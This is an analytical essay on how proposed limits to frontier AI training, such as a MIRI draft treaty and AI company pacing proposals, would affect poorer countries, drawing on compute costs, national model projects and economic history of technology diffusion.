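The draft also restricts software research that would greatly reduce the compute needed to train general AI, because such methods would let people build dangerous systems without large, visible data centres. Member states could not fund, teach or publish research that officials prohibited. The draft still allows and encourages work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. But a university with few chips has more reason than a rich company to look for training methods that need less compute, so the restriction would close one of the few ways for a poorly equipped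 laboratory to contribute to general AI.

### Who decides, who pays and who gains

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which would appoint the Director-General and set policy by consensus. Each could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could add members, and MIRI's researchers expect the candidates to be states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. A country with neither might at most be invited to join a discussion. If it thought inspectors had unfairly refused a training run, it could complain to the two governments that had sent them.

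The budget is more favourable to poorer countries. Only members of the Executive Council would pay the coalition's regular expenses, in line with the principle that those most able to pay should bear the cost. Other states would still each have to set up a domestic agency to enforce the research rules and bring their own chips into declared facilities.

The draft gives countries few enforceable claims to the benefits of AI. Its preamble refers to preserving access to those benefits, following the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the researchers suggest attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But the articles on training, chips and research do not oblige anyone to supply a poorer country with models or computing power.

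Staying outside would be worse. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent supervised chips over the internet, at least at first, but the commentary raises the possibility of ending that too, along with access to AI models. A poorer country that stayed out to protect its right to build could therefore lose its access.

### The companies' proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives, and Willison, a software blogger, later put their number at 1,324. In the text quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately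 pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say the world may need the option to buy time, but competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone.

The statement contains no threshold and does not ask for a slowdown now, so it would not stop a poorer country from doing anything. But methods of verifying what chips are doing could help enforce a strict cap as well as a loose one, so poorer countries have a reason to care who designs those methods, even before anyone proposes a threshold.

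Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. In the first step, the only one Anthropic committed to immediately, outside evaluators would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, nevertheless described the essay as a call to slow down at once. In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent this. In the third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

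Amodei's follow-up in November contained five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier in general. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

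These delays are short compared with a ban that might last for decades. If each generation of models had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor, and nothing else changed, the fifth generation would arrive eight to twelve months late. People in poorer countries would still get a better medical or teaching tool, but later, and some might suffer because of the delay. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because he expects AI to reduce poverty and disease. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts such benefits more than he argues for them, and judging by the essays alone, the complaint is fair.

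The only deliberate limit on building AI in the essays is the export controls meant to hold back Chinese AI. In the November essay, Amodei wants the United States to keep these controls while cooperating with China on safety. For developers elsewhere who adapt existing models, Anthropic's position on open-weight models matters more. Willison quotes the company as saying that it has never advocated banning them, although it does want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on large quantities of a stronger model's output. A crackdown would still allow fine-tuning but would deny latecomers a cheap way to catch up.

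### Four forms of restraint

The proposals range from slowing progress to withdrawing systems already in use. The table shows what each form of restraint would deny a poorer country, assuming the rules apply to every country and narrow AI remains legal.

| Form of restraint | Adopting | Adapting | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress, as in Amodei's essays | Open, but better tools arrive later | Open, but better base models arrive later | Open, with waiting periods at the frontier |
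| Freeze at today's level | Open for existing tools; closed for more capable ones | Open for existing base models; closed for more capable ones | Open up to today's level; closed above it |
| Cap below today's level, as in the MIRI draft | Open for existing tools, if inspectors can verify the chips | Open for small projects; approval for larger ones; closed above 10²³ FLOP | Approval from 10²² FLOP; closed above 10²⁴ FLOP |
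| Withdrawal of existing systems | Closed for the withdrawn systems | Closed wherever the base model is withdrawn | Closed at or above the withdrawn level |

A freeze and a cap below today's level would have almost the same effect on people who only use AI, because both leave current tools in place. The difference matters much more to a country that hopes to train its own models. Only withdrawal would take away tools people already rely on, and states would find it hard to enforce against anyone who had downloaded the weights.

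### Catching up under a freeze

A freeze would stop the leaders' training compute from growing while others' continued to grow. Suppose a latecomer can afford 1 percent of the compute in the largest training run and doubles its compute every year. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. With fourfold growth and no restraint, the leaders' advantage would grow from 100-fold to 3,200-fold in five years. Under a freeze, it would shrink to about threefold in five years and disappear in under seven.

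*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If the latecomer could use these improvements while doubling its compute, it would match today's frontier models in about two and a half years. The draft's research ban would remove most of these gains, so the latecomer would again need nearly seven years. Under the draft's threshold, it would have to stop long before reaching that level.

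The doubling is only an assumption, and a country in a debt crisis might not manage it. But MIRI's researchers also take catching up seriously. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without binding the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That developer might well be in a rich country. Still, the estimate is a reason not to treat today's list of frontier countries as permanent, and it explains why the draft extends the limits to everyone.

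A freeze could be better than an unrestrained race for a poorer country that wants an AI industry. The country would still give up models more capable than today's, and it could catch up only if it were allowed to train models as capable as those the leaders already had.

### Fixing the leaders' advantage

A cap below today's level would prevent newcomers from using as much compute to train a model as existing developers already have. Under the MIRI draft, the owner of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP before the agreement could keep running and selling it, while a newcomer could use no more than a tenth of that amount for training. Poorer countries' complaint about past training is strongest under this kind of cap.

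Other parts of the draft would reinforce the advantage. The Executive Council could limit yearly production of AI chips to replacements and a modest expansion, which would favour countries that already have many chips. The research rules would keep outsiders from rediscovering methods that the leading companies had never published. The agreement might also freeze the choice of open models, because once it took effect nobody could train a new one to match the best private models. That gap would last unless the private models' owners released them.

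Amodei's plan for coordinated pacing explicitly aims to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the United States' lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. That is a reason for having someone else set the pace, though it does not show that the danger is unreal. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises an earlier version of Amodei's approach as a closed group of states, and argues that a system excluding much of the world will struggle to achieve verification and legitimacy. Countries outside the group would still face the risks without having any say over the limits.

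MIRI's researchers would reply that the leaders would lose the most under their agreement. They list the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks, and the companies that now spend the most on training would have to abandon their largest projects. This is true of future growth, but a company barred from improving its product can still profit from a rule that keeps new competitors from matching it.

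The harm to users would depend on how many suppliers remained. Dozens of large models exist, and several are free to download, so no single owner could easily raise prices for ordinary tasks. Companies could also use their training chips to run existing models, which might make access cheaper for a time. Users of the most capable private models would be harmed more, because the few companies that own them might face no new rivals for decades.

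The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for treating leaders and latecomers more equally. MIRI's researchers cite the treaty, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, to show that countries have accepted limits below their current strength. The corresponding rule for AI would make companies retire every model trained above the cap. Unlike scrapping a battleship, retiring a model would take it away from everyone who used it, including clinics and other users in poorer countries. A treaty could instead let the old models run and require their owners to license them to latecomers on fair terms. That would protect access and some of the work of adapting models, but it would not give anyone new the right to build above the cap.

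## Counts and country cases: who can build general AI

A ban on training deprives a country of an industry only if the country could have built one. The comparison with coal assumes that almost any country can burn coal but very few can train a frontier model. Counts of power stations and models support the assumption about models much better than the one about coal.

### Countries that burn coal

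Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (2026), a survey by a group that tracks energy projects, lists 73 countries and territories with a working coal-fired unit of at least 30 megawatts. About 124 of the 193 UN members have no such unit. A few, such as Britain and Portugal, have closed their coal plants, but most have had none this century.

About 40 of the 73 economies are low- or middle-income, roughly a third of all economies in those groups. Only three are low-income: North Korea, Madagascar and Niger. Together they have 3.4 of the world's 2,200 gigawatts of coal power capacity, nearly all of it in North Korea. These figures miss some coal use because the survey's database, Global Energy Monitor's *Global Coal Plant Tracker*, leaves out smaller units and plants that burn coal for purposes other than electricity, such as cement works.

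The World Coal Association, an industry body now called FutureCoal, has estimated that around 70 countries have recoverable coal reserves. About 70 countries also have coal plants, but the two lists differ. Mozambique exports coal, and developers have proposed more than 6 gigawatts of coal plants there since 2010, but none is running and most of the proposals are no longer active. Bangladesh has 7.2 gigawatts of coal plants, although Global Energy Monitor describes coal power in South Asia outside India as largely dependent on imports.

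Money is often the obstacle to building coal plants. In Africa, developers cancelled or shelved roughly three quarters of those proposed over the past decade, and many that went ahead had strong government backing or foreign investment. Chinese state lenders largely stopped financing large coal plants abroad after President Xi Jinping promised in 2021 that China would build no more of them. Zambia kept its right to burn coal, but a Zambian utility had fewer places to borrow. So coal power in the poorest countries also tends to depend on equipment and loans that foreigners can withhold.

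The contrast with AI is therefore weaker than it first looks, but it remains because coal is useful on a small scale. Niger gets electricity from 30 megawatts of coal capacity, and developers in Zimbabwe have proposed one plant to supply a gold mine and another for a ferrochrome works. According to Global Energy Monitor's mid-2026 update, ten countries account for 96 percent of coal development, which covers plants planned or under construction, and these include poor countries such as Zimbabwe, Bangladesh and Mongolia. None of these three would be on a comparable list for frontier AI.

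### Countries that train frontier models

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. By extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It does not project how many countries the models' owners will come from, and so far they have come from very few. Poleg, a technology writer, used Epoch AI's database to chart each country's share of frontier training compute up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China had nearly all of it.

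The database covers notable models that their developers have documented in some way, so it could miss a secret project but is unlikely to have missed a whole country. Stanford University's AI Index, which takes its counts from the same database, listed 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

More developers can work at smaller scales. The World Bank counts at least 94 companies that developed more than 250 foundation models, general models that others build applications on, between 2018 and 2024. They released over half of these models under some form of open licence. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* sets its threshold at 10²³ FLOP, which it equates with a training cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A mid-sized company or a university with a generous donor could pay that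 much.

The largest computing clusters are about as concentrated as the models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, though its data covered only a fraction of the world's machines. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025, fewer than half the number with coal plants. Africa has about 1 percent of global AI computing capacity, according to The Hans India's *Great AI Divide*. The continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so its capacity per person is about a twentieth of the world average.

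### What a frontier training run costs

Developers rarely publish what they spend. *70 Years of AI*, Malik's personal project built on Epoch AI's data up to 2025, gives $388 million as the highest estimated cost of training a single model. Such estimates usually include chip costs only for the share of the chips' working life that the training run uses, so a country starting from nothing would also have to buy or rent a cluster. The hardware alone in xAI's Colossus cluster cost more than $7 billion.

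Liberia, a low-income country, had a national budget of about $880 million in 2025. Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, budgeted roughly $33 billion for the fiscal year starting in July 2025.

| Expense | Share of Liberia's budget | Share of Kenya's budget |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier training run ($388 million) | 44 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Hardware for one leading cluster ($7 billion) | about 800 percent | 21 percent |

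Liberia almost certainly could not afford to build general AI. A single training run would take a manageable share of Kenya's total budget, but much of that budget may not be free to spend. Sirimanne and Tesfachew note in *How developing countries can make the most of AI* that wages and debt service take up to 80 percent of public spending in many developing economies. If they took 80 percent in Kenya, the government would have $6.6 billion left for everything else, less than the cost of the cluster.

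A country that settled for a model slightly behind the frontier could pay far less. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips and that renting them for the final run would have cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, which probably cost much more than the final run. Even at ten times the price, dozens of governments could have afforded such a model. Almost no country outside the rich world and China has produced one, so a lack of money for chips can't be the whole explanation.

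The World Bank points to the advantages of places that already have an AI industry. Companies gather where researchers live, researchers move to where the companies are, and much of what researchers know about training large models is never published. A larger user base also brings in more data and spreads the cost of development. A ministry with enough money can buy chips quickly, but money alone won't get it a few hundred people who have already trained a frontier model.

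### China

China is a developing country under the United Nations climate convention, and it is the main exception to the sceptic's claims about poorer countries. It owns 56 percent of the world's operating coal capacity, and together China and the United States own nearly all of the world's frontier training compute. Alibaba and Tencent are among the leading listed AI companies, and ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the leading private ones.

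A cap at or below the frontier would stop work these companies are doing now. They would lose sales, and some of their engineers would lose the jobs they trained for. This is a loss of production, like the one China would have suffered if a treaty had capped its coal burning in 1995. But China now has an advantage it lacked then, because no cap on frontier AI can work without its consent. It can therefore bargain for compensation in a way that Kenya can't.

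A delegate who says that restraint would deny "developing countries" their AI industry is mostly describing China, whose loss would not be typical. But about a fifth of the 6.8 billion people in poorer countries live in China, and China and India together account for about 42 percent. It is therefore much safer to claim that most poorer countries would lose only access than to claim the same of most of their people.

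### How far India belongs with China

India has much of what a country needs to build general AI. According to the World Bank, its developers do more AI work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, than those of any rich country except the United States. India's size accounts for part of this. In the Bank's figures, which exclude China, India has 50,460 leading AI authors and inventors, second only to the United States with 220,520. But it also had the largest net outflow of such people among the countries shown, averaging around 200 a month from 2011 to 2024. The United States had a net inflow of almost the same size.

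The Indian government has also started to fund AI. In 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission with about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission pays part of the cost of chips at private data centres, and by early 2026 it offered start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 chips at under a dollar an hour each. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, got 4,096 H100 chips for about six months to build a national language model.

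Sarvam's largest model, released in 2026, has 105 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for each token. The company trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, which works out to about 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute. DeepSeek-V3 used more than four times as much, and a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 135 times as much.

India could close some of that gap with chips it already has. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, Sarvam's 4,096 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months. If all 38,000 chips were H100s linked in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about eleven weeks, but they are of several types, and the mission spreads them among many providers and users. Putting them into one cluster would take them away from hundreds of smaller projects, and the resulting model would only match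 what xAI had released in early 2025.

India does not build at the frontier now, but it isn't in Liberia's position either. A five-year cap set at the 2026 frontier would probably block little that India was going to produce. If the cap lasted twenty years, India could make a strong case that it had lost an industry. A threshold near 10²⁴ FLOP would affect India immediately, because Sarvam's next model would presumably be larger than its last.

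### National and regional models

Several other projects are called "sovereign", but they differ a good deal in how much their developers built. Some developers trained a model from random weights, while others continued training a foreign open-weight model on local text. The table applies the same rule of thumb to the developers' own figures for model size and training data.

| Model | Parameters | Developer's own training (FLOP) | Training already in the foreign base model (FLOP) |
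|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM, South Africa | 0.4 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | None |
| First SEA-LION, Singapore | 7 billion | 4 × 10²² | None |
| SEA-LION built on Qwen3, Singapore | 32 billion | 2 × 10²² | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Sarvam's 105B model, India | 105 billion (about 10 billion active) | 7 × 10²³ | None |

Having trained a model from scratch is a poor measure of how near a country is to the frontier. Lelapa AI, a South African start-up, trained InkubaLM from scratch on 2.4 billion tokens in English, French and five African languages. This took about a seventeen-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP, far below any proposed cap. Its developers meant the model to be small enough for low-cost computers and for languages with little written text.

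AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained the first versions of SEA-LION itself, then switched to adapting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. For the version built on Qwen3, Alibaba had already done more than 99 percent of the training. The switch gave AI Singapore a much stronger model with about half the computation used to train its first 7-billion-parameter model. Singapore is a rich country and committed about $52 million to the wider programme, but companies in poorer countries have built on the result. In Indonesia, Indosat and GoTo based their Sahabat-AI on SEA-LION models that had been adapted from American ones.

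Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 with partners across Latin America. It is a 70-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its initial budget was about $550,000, which at $2.50 a chip-hour would rent only about a twentieth of the computation Meta used to train the original. With that budget, the center and its partners could either adapt someone else's model or build a far smaller one.

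Sarvam has both adapted an existing model and built its own. Before its 105-billion-parameter model, it released one based on a model from the French company Mistral. A team that learns by adapting models can later build one, and it may return to adapting if that serves its users better. *An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that developing economies cannot match the leaders' investment but notes that competing models have come from Latin America and Southeast Asia. "Competing" is a fair description for local languages, but all of these projects are far behind in general ability.

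It is much less clear how many people use these models than how their developers made them. Sarvam has an agreement to supply voice tools to the agency that runs India's national identity system, and GoTo has put Sahabat-AI into its consumer apps. Both are promising outlets, but an app's popularity may have little to do with the national model inside it.

### Other places in the value chain

A country can earn money from AI without training any model. The World Bank sees an opportunity in mature chips, the older and simpler chips used in cars, appliances and the equipment around AI processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each costs at least $220 million. The machines for mature chips cost between $5 million and $90 million. That is still far more than most low-income countries can afford, but middle-income countries with some experience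 in electronics can consider making these chips.

Some poorer countries mine minerals used in chipmaking. In 2025 the Democratic Republic of the Congo produced 52 percent of the world's tantalum, which chipmakers need for capacitors, and Rwanda produced 16 percent. But mining is often the least profitable stage. Guinea has the largest reserves of bauxite, from which refiners extract gallium for semiconductors. In 2022 it sent 81.5 percent of its bauxite exports to China, which produces 99 percent of the world's gallium.

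People in poorer countries also label data and check models' answers. Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, at less than $2 an hour, to help make ChatGPT less toxic. The work is badly paid and can be distressing, but it is part of producing AI, and it depends directly on companies elsewhere training new models. If a cap reduced that training, some Kenyans could lose their jobs even though Kenya had no frontier model of its own. Adapting existing models to new languages would create some similar work, though probably for different people.

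Cheap electricity may not be enough for a country's data centres to compete in selling computation abroad. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, tested this for the World Bank with a trade model of 85 countries, in which each can export computation but faces costs from delivery, regulation and buyers' distrust. In the model, several developing countries could produce computation cheaply, but few became competitive exporters. Hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price, so total production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20 percent.

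A rough calculation shows how easily higher interest rates can cancel the advantage of cheap power. Suppose a chip and its share of a server cost $31,000 and last four years, which comes to about 89 cents an hour. The chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling, so paying 3 cents a kilowatt-hour for power instead of 8 saves the operator 5 cents an hour. But if lenders charge five percentage points more because they distrust the government, and on average half the price is still owed, the extra interest comes to about 9 cents an hour. The chip then costs about 4 cents an hour more to run in the country with cheap power.

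A financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, points to slow power connections as a different obstacle. In the model, the wait for a connection affects a data centre's returns much more than energy prices or tax breaks do. The work is meant to help democracies win the AI race, but a slow grid connection costs an investor money under any government. Water can also be a limit. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that data centres are among the fastest-growing industrial users of water in India and compete with farms for it in Brazil.

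Governments have nonetheless offered generous tax breaks, including an Indian tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud and data-centre companies. The World Bank worries that countries will undercut one another and leave the public with the risk while companies take the profit. Taken with Carnegie's result, the tax breaks suggest that some governments are giving up a lot of revenue to offer investors something they care about less than a prompt grid connection.

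Applications are the most accessible part of the AI value chain, because a developer can build on a foreign model with a laptop and a cloud account. The World Bank finds that exports in the chain and AI start-up activity are growing in low- and middle-income countries, but that only a few firms capture value. It also finds that the countries that export most in the chain are largely the ones that use AI most. Use could lead to production, or competent firms and reliable electricity could help with both.

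The effect of restraint on these earnings depends on where in the supply chain a country works. A cap on training would affect data labellers and suppliers of new data centres fairly soon. An application developer in São Paulo could keep using existing models and would miss only the improvements.

### The argument over national programmes

How much a poorer country loses if it isn't allowed to build general AI depends partly on whether building it would have been a good use of its money. High public debt is one problem. Grigorian, writing for the Center for Global Development in November 2026, adds that governments often measure the full budgetary cost of AI industrial policy poorly. Tax holidays, guarantees and cheap land don't appear as spending, so a programme can look affordable when it isn't. Grigorian recommends that governments improve governance and the business environment so that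 firms can use existing AI productively. Sirimanne and Tesfachew also recommend deploying frontier models that are already available.

In *Sovereign AI*, Vota (2026) is more suspicious of the idea. Vota points out that its loudest advocate is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips for sovereign AI projects. That is a good reason for buyers to seek independent advice before signing a contract, though Nvidia's interest in selling doesn't prove that buying is a mistake.

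In a separate report, the World Bank argues that developing countries with more digital experience should not be "only passive consumers" of AI, because large scale and network effects let the leading firms that make and own the technology capture most of the gains. It recommends that these countries adapt models to local demand and even become producers, while the least prepared countries start with finished tools.

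Security of supply gives them another reason, since a country that relies on foreign models can lose access to them through a political dispute or a change in a company's plans. Meta, for instance, used to publish the weights of its strongest models, but its newer Muse Spark is proprietary. *The Infrastructure of Intelligence Is the New Development Divide*, from DRI, a development institute at New York University, accepts that most countries will depend on foreign cloud providers. It argues that the main question is whether they can finance that access on terms that leave them some control.

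These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern very different sums. Grigorian's argument is convincing against a low-income government that wants to borrow for a large cluster, but it has little force against Latam-GPT's $550,000, which is less than many ministries spend on consultants. India's programme costs less than a dollar per Indian over five years and would be worth having even if it only kept some engineers in the country. For a frontier model, however, the World Bank's argument about profits counts against most latecomers. If the winner takes most of the gains, a country that spends a billion dollars to come tenth may get very little back. Whether protection could help such a country catch up is a question for economic history.

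### Whether the barrier will last

Matching a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, while staying at the frontier gets more expensive. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that AI development budgets grow about two- to threefold a year and that the power needed to train a frontier model doubles annually. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Starting from the $388 million training run of 2025, and holding the price of chips constant, these rates give the following costs.

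| Year | Matching the 2025 frontier | A new frontier run, if budgets double | A new frontier run, if budgets triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $388 million | $388 million | $388 million |
| 2026 | $129 million | $776 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2027 | $43 million | $1.6 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2028 | $14 million | $3.1 billion | $10 billion |
| 2029 | $5 million | $6.2 billion | $31 billion |

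The last rows aren't forecasts, because budgets can't triple forever and latecomers benefit from better methods only if somebody publishes them or they discover the methods themselves. Still, the direction is fairly clear. By the end of the decade, a middle-income country could plausibly afford to train a model as capable as the best of 2025, but it would be even further behind the frontier than it is now.

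The falling cost matters most under a long freeze, when latecomers could catch up. If the treaty also barred everyone from training even up to the frozen level, countries that had no means of producing AI at that level when they signed would lose the chance to do so later.

Part of the barrier is deliberate. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and the related supply chain since 2018, according to the World Bank. The tightest controls apply to China, whose companies may not buy Nvidia's best chips or ASML's most advanced machines. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules. China's share of frontier compute therefore reflects these limits and would probably be larger without them.

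Lack of money has held back other poorer countries more than the controls have. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries, including India and Kenya, to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over about two years. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect. Even under that rule, a country that bought its full allowance and linked the chips together could have trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. The chips and their servers would have cost about $1.6 billion, which very few of the countries subject to the limit could have afforded.

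A future rule could be stricter, because countries that can't make advanced chips depend on the existing suppliers. That dependence also limits how the United States can argue for a cap. It can reasonably tell Liberia that a ban on frontier training takes away nothing Liberia could have built, but it can't say that to a country that lacks chips because of US export controls.

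## Economic history: making technology and using it

The claim that most poorer countries would lose "only access" assumes that using a technology does less for a country than making it. Economists have two centuries of evidence on this, from the cotton spindle to the mobile phone. Differences in technology use seem to explain much of the gap between rich and poor countries. But some latecomers also gained a lot by building industries in which they had seemed unlikely to succeed.

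### Where productivity growth comes from

Very few countries have invented much of the technology they use. In 1995 the seven largest industrialised economies accounted for about 84 percent of the world's spending on research and development. Keller's survey of the field, *International Technology Diffusion* (2004), concludes that foreign technology accounts for 90 percent or more of productivity growth in most countries.

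Economists can't directly observe technology moving between countries, so they estimate how strongly a country's productivity responds to research at home and abroad. In the estimates that Keller cites, a country's own research accounts for about 60 percent of productivity growth in the United States, 35 percent in Japan, 11 to 16 percent in Germany, France and Britain, and about 10 percent in nine smaller rich countries, leaving a foreign share of about 90 percent in that last group. Poorer countries have very little comparable data, so Keller extends the pattern to them. Another set of estimates in the survey implies a foreign share of only about 60 percent for smaller rich countries. A 90 percent share is therefore a plausible guess for Kenya or Bangladesh, but nobody has measured it there.

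Foreign technology also takes effort to use. Much of what engineers know about running a machine never gets into a manual. In one set of cases, multinational companies spent an average of almost 20 percent of a project's cost on transferring technology to their own subsidiaries. Keller suspects that, among countries of the same size, domestic effort matters more in the poorer ones. For AI, that effort is mostly adapting foreign models, which a team can do only if it has access to them.

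### Late adoption and shallow use

A country can fall behind by getting a technology late, or by getting it and then using little of it. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated the delay for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They inferred when each technology arrived from how its use grew. On a logarithmic scale, the number of telephones in a country rises steeply at first and then settles into a steady trend. These curves have much the same shape everywhere, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply started recently.

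On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Using a model of economic growth, Comin and Hobijn found that these delays account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries. In a 2008 draft of the same paper, they noted that Japan and later the fast-growing East Asian economies cut their delays substantially during their years of rapid development. Faster adoption may have made them richer, but growth may also have paid for the adoption.

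Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries differ about five times as much in their adoption of a typical technology as in income per head. The gap for any one technology narrows by about 4 percent a year, but new technologies open new gaps.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured how deeply countries used a technology once they had it. Two countries may get their first telephones in the same year, yet one may still have far fewer decades later. Some of that difference reflects income, so Comin and Mestieri adjusted for income and treated the rest as a difference in intensity of use. They covered 25 technologies in 139 countries. The table gives some of their averages.

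| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay in adoption | Average intensity of use (Western countries = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47 |

Delays in adopting new technologies shrank from more than a century to a few years, and they shrank most in the countries that had been slowest. Consistent with this, the World Bank estimates that steam engines spread in lower-income countries about 80 years late, and finds that ChatGPT is reaching users much faster than the internet did. But poorer countries lag further behind Western countries in how intensively they use recent technologies than they did with older ones.

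Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, an almost fourfold increase in the gap. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in technology adoption alone would have widened the gap 2.9-fold, which they count as about 75 percent of the increase. Delays in adopting technologies accounted for most of this effect in the nineteenth century, and less extensive use after adoption accounted for most of it in the twentieth.

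This is strong evidence that access is not a minor matter, although Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity of use diverged. For example, a country with bad roads buys few lorries, and the bad roads may keep it poor in other ways too. If so, more lorries would help less than the model implies.

"Use" in these studies includes a lot of production. A spindle in use is part of a spinning mill, and economists measure the use of electric furnaces by the steel they produce. A country didn't have to invent the spindle to have a textile industry. A country that loses access to a technology may therefore also lose production in the industries that would have used it.

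Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and found a possible break in the trend. Among inventions made before 1990, the later a technology appeared, the less developing economies used it relative to advanced ones. Relative use fell by about 0.29 percent for each later year of invention, or roughly a quarter over a century. But for second-, third- and fourth-generation mobile networks, use in developing economies reached 110, 98 and 135 percent of the level in advanced economies.

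Those last figures are less encouraging than they look. For mobile networks, Fink and colleagues counted everyone living within range of a signal, so a farmer who lives near a 4G mast but can't afford a smartphone counts as covered. For the internet, they estimate average intensity at about 44 percent. AI may well follow the internet, since the World Bank finds that developing countries still lag in adopting AI.

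How much a country uses a technology can matter more than a short delay in getting it. Suppose full use would raise a country's income by 10 percent, and half as much use would raise it by 5 percent. A two-year delay costs the country a fifth of one year's income in total. Using the technology half as much costs 5 percent of income every year, so the total loss is just as large after four years and keeps growing. If AI resembles earlier technologies, a limit on the speed of AI development that delays better models by a year or two would probably cost poorer countries less than weak electricity grids and a shortage of skills will. The adoption studies don't support the same conclusion about a permanent ban, because they cover only technologies that somebody was free to develop.

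### Protecting a new industry

The argument for making things at home is much older than these studies. Alexander Hamilton in the United States and Friedrich List in Germany wanted to shield young industries from foreign competition until they had learned enough to compete. The economist Ha-Joon Chang revived the argument in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), claiming that today's rich countries industrialised behind tariffs and subsidies and then urged free trade on others. By Chang's figures, American tariffs on manufactured imports averaged 40 to 50 percent in 1875. A critic of AI restraint could make a similar charge against countries that trained AI models without limits and now want to limit others.

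Chang's history shows that countries grew under protection, but it can't establish that protection caused the growth. The United States had abundant land and a large home market as well as tariffs, and other countries with high tariffs stayed poor. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) uses the Napoleonic Wars as a better test.

Britain then led the world in mechanised cotton spinning, and French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much as British yarn. In 1806 Napoleon closed the Continent's ports to British goods to weaken Britain, not to help French spinners. Smugglers still got British yarn into France, increasingly through southern Europe. Northern spinners got much more protection than southern ones, because the journey to northern France became much longer and more expensive while the journey to the south changed fairly little.

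In an earlier draft, Juhász (2015) worked out the cheapest route from London to each French department before and during the wars, then compared the change in effective distance with the change in spindles per head between 1803 and 1812. The French Empire's total rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million. Moving a department from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the increase in distance raised its predicted number of spindles by about as many as the average department had in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain, showed no such effect.

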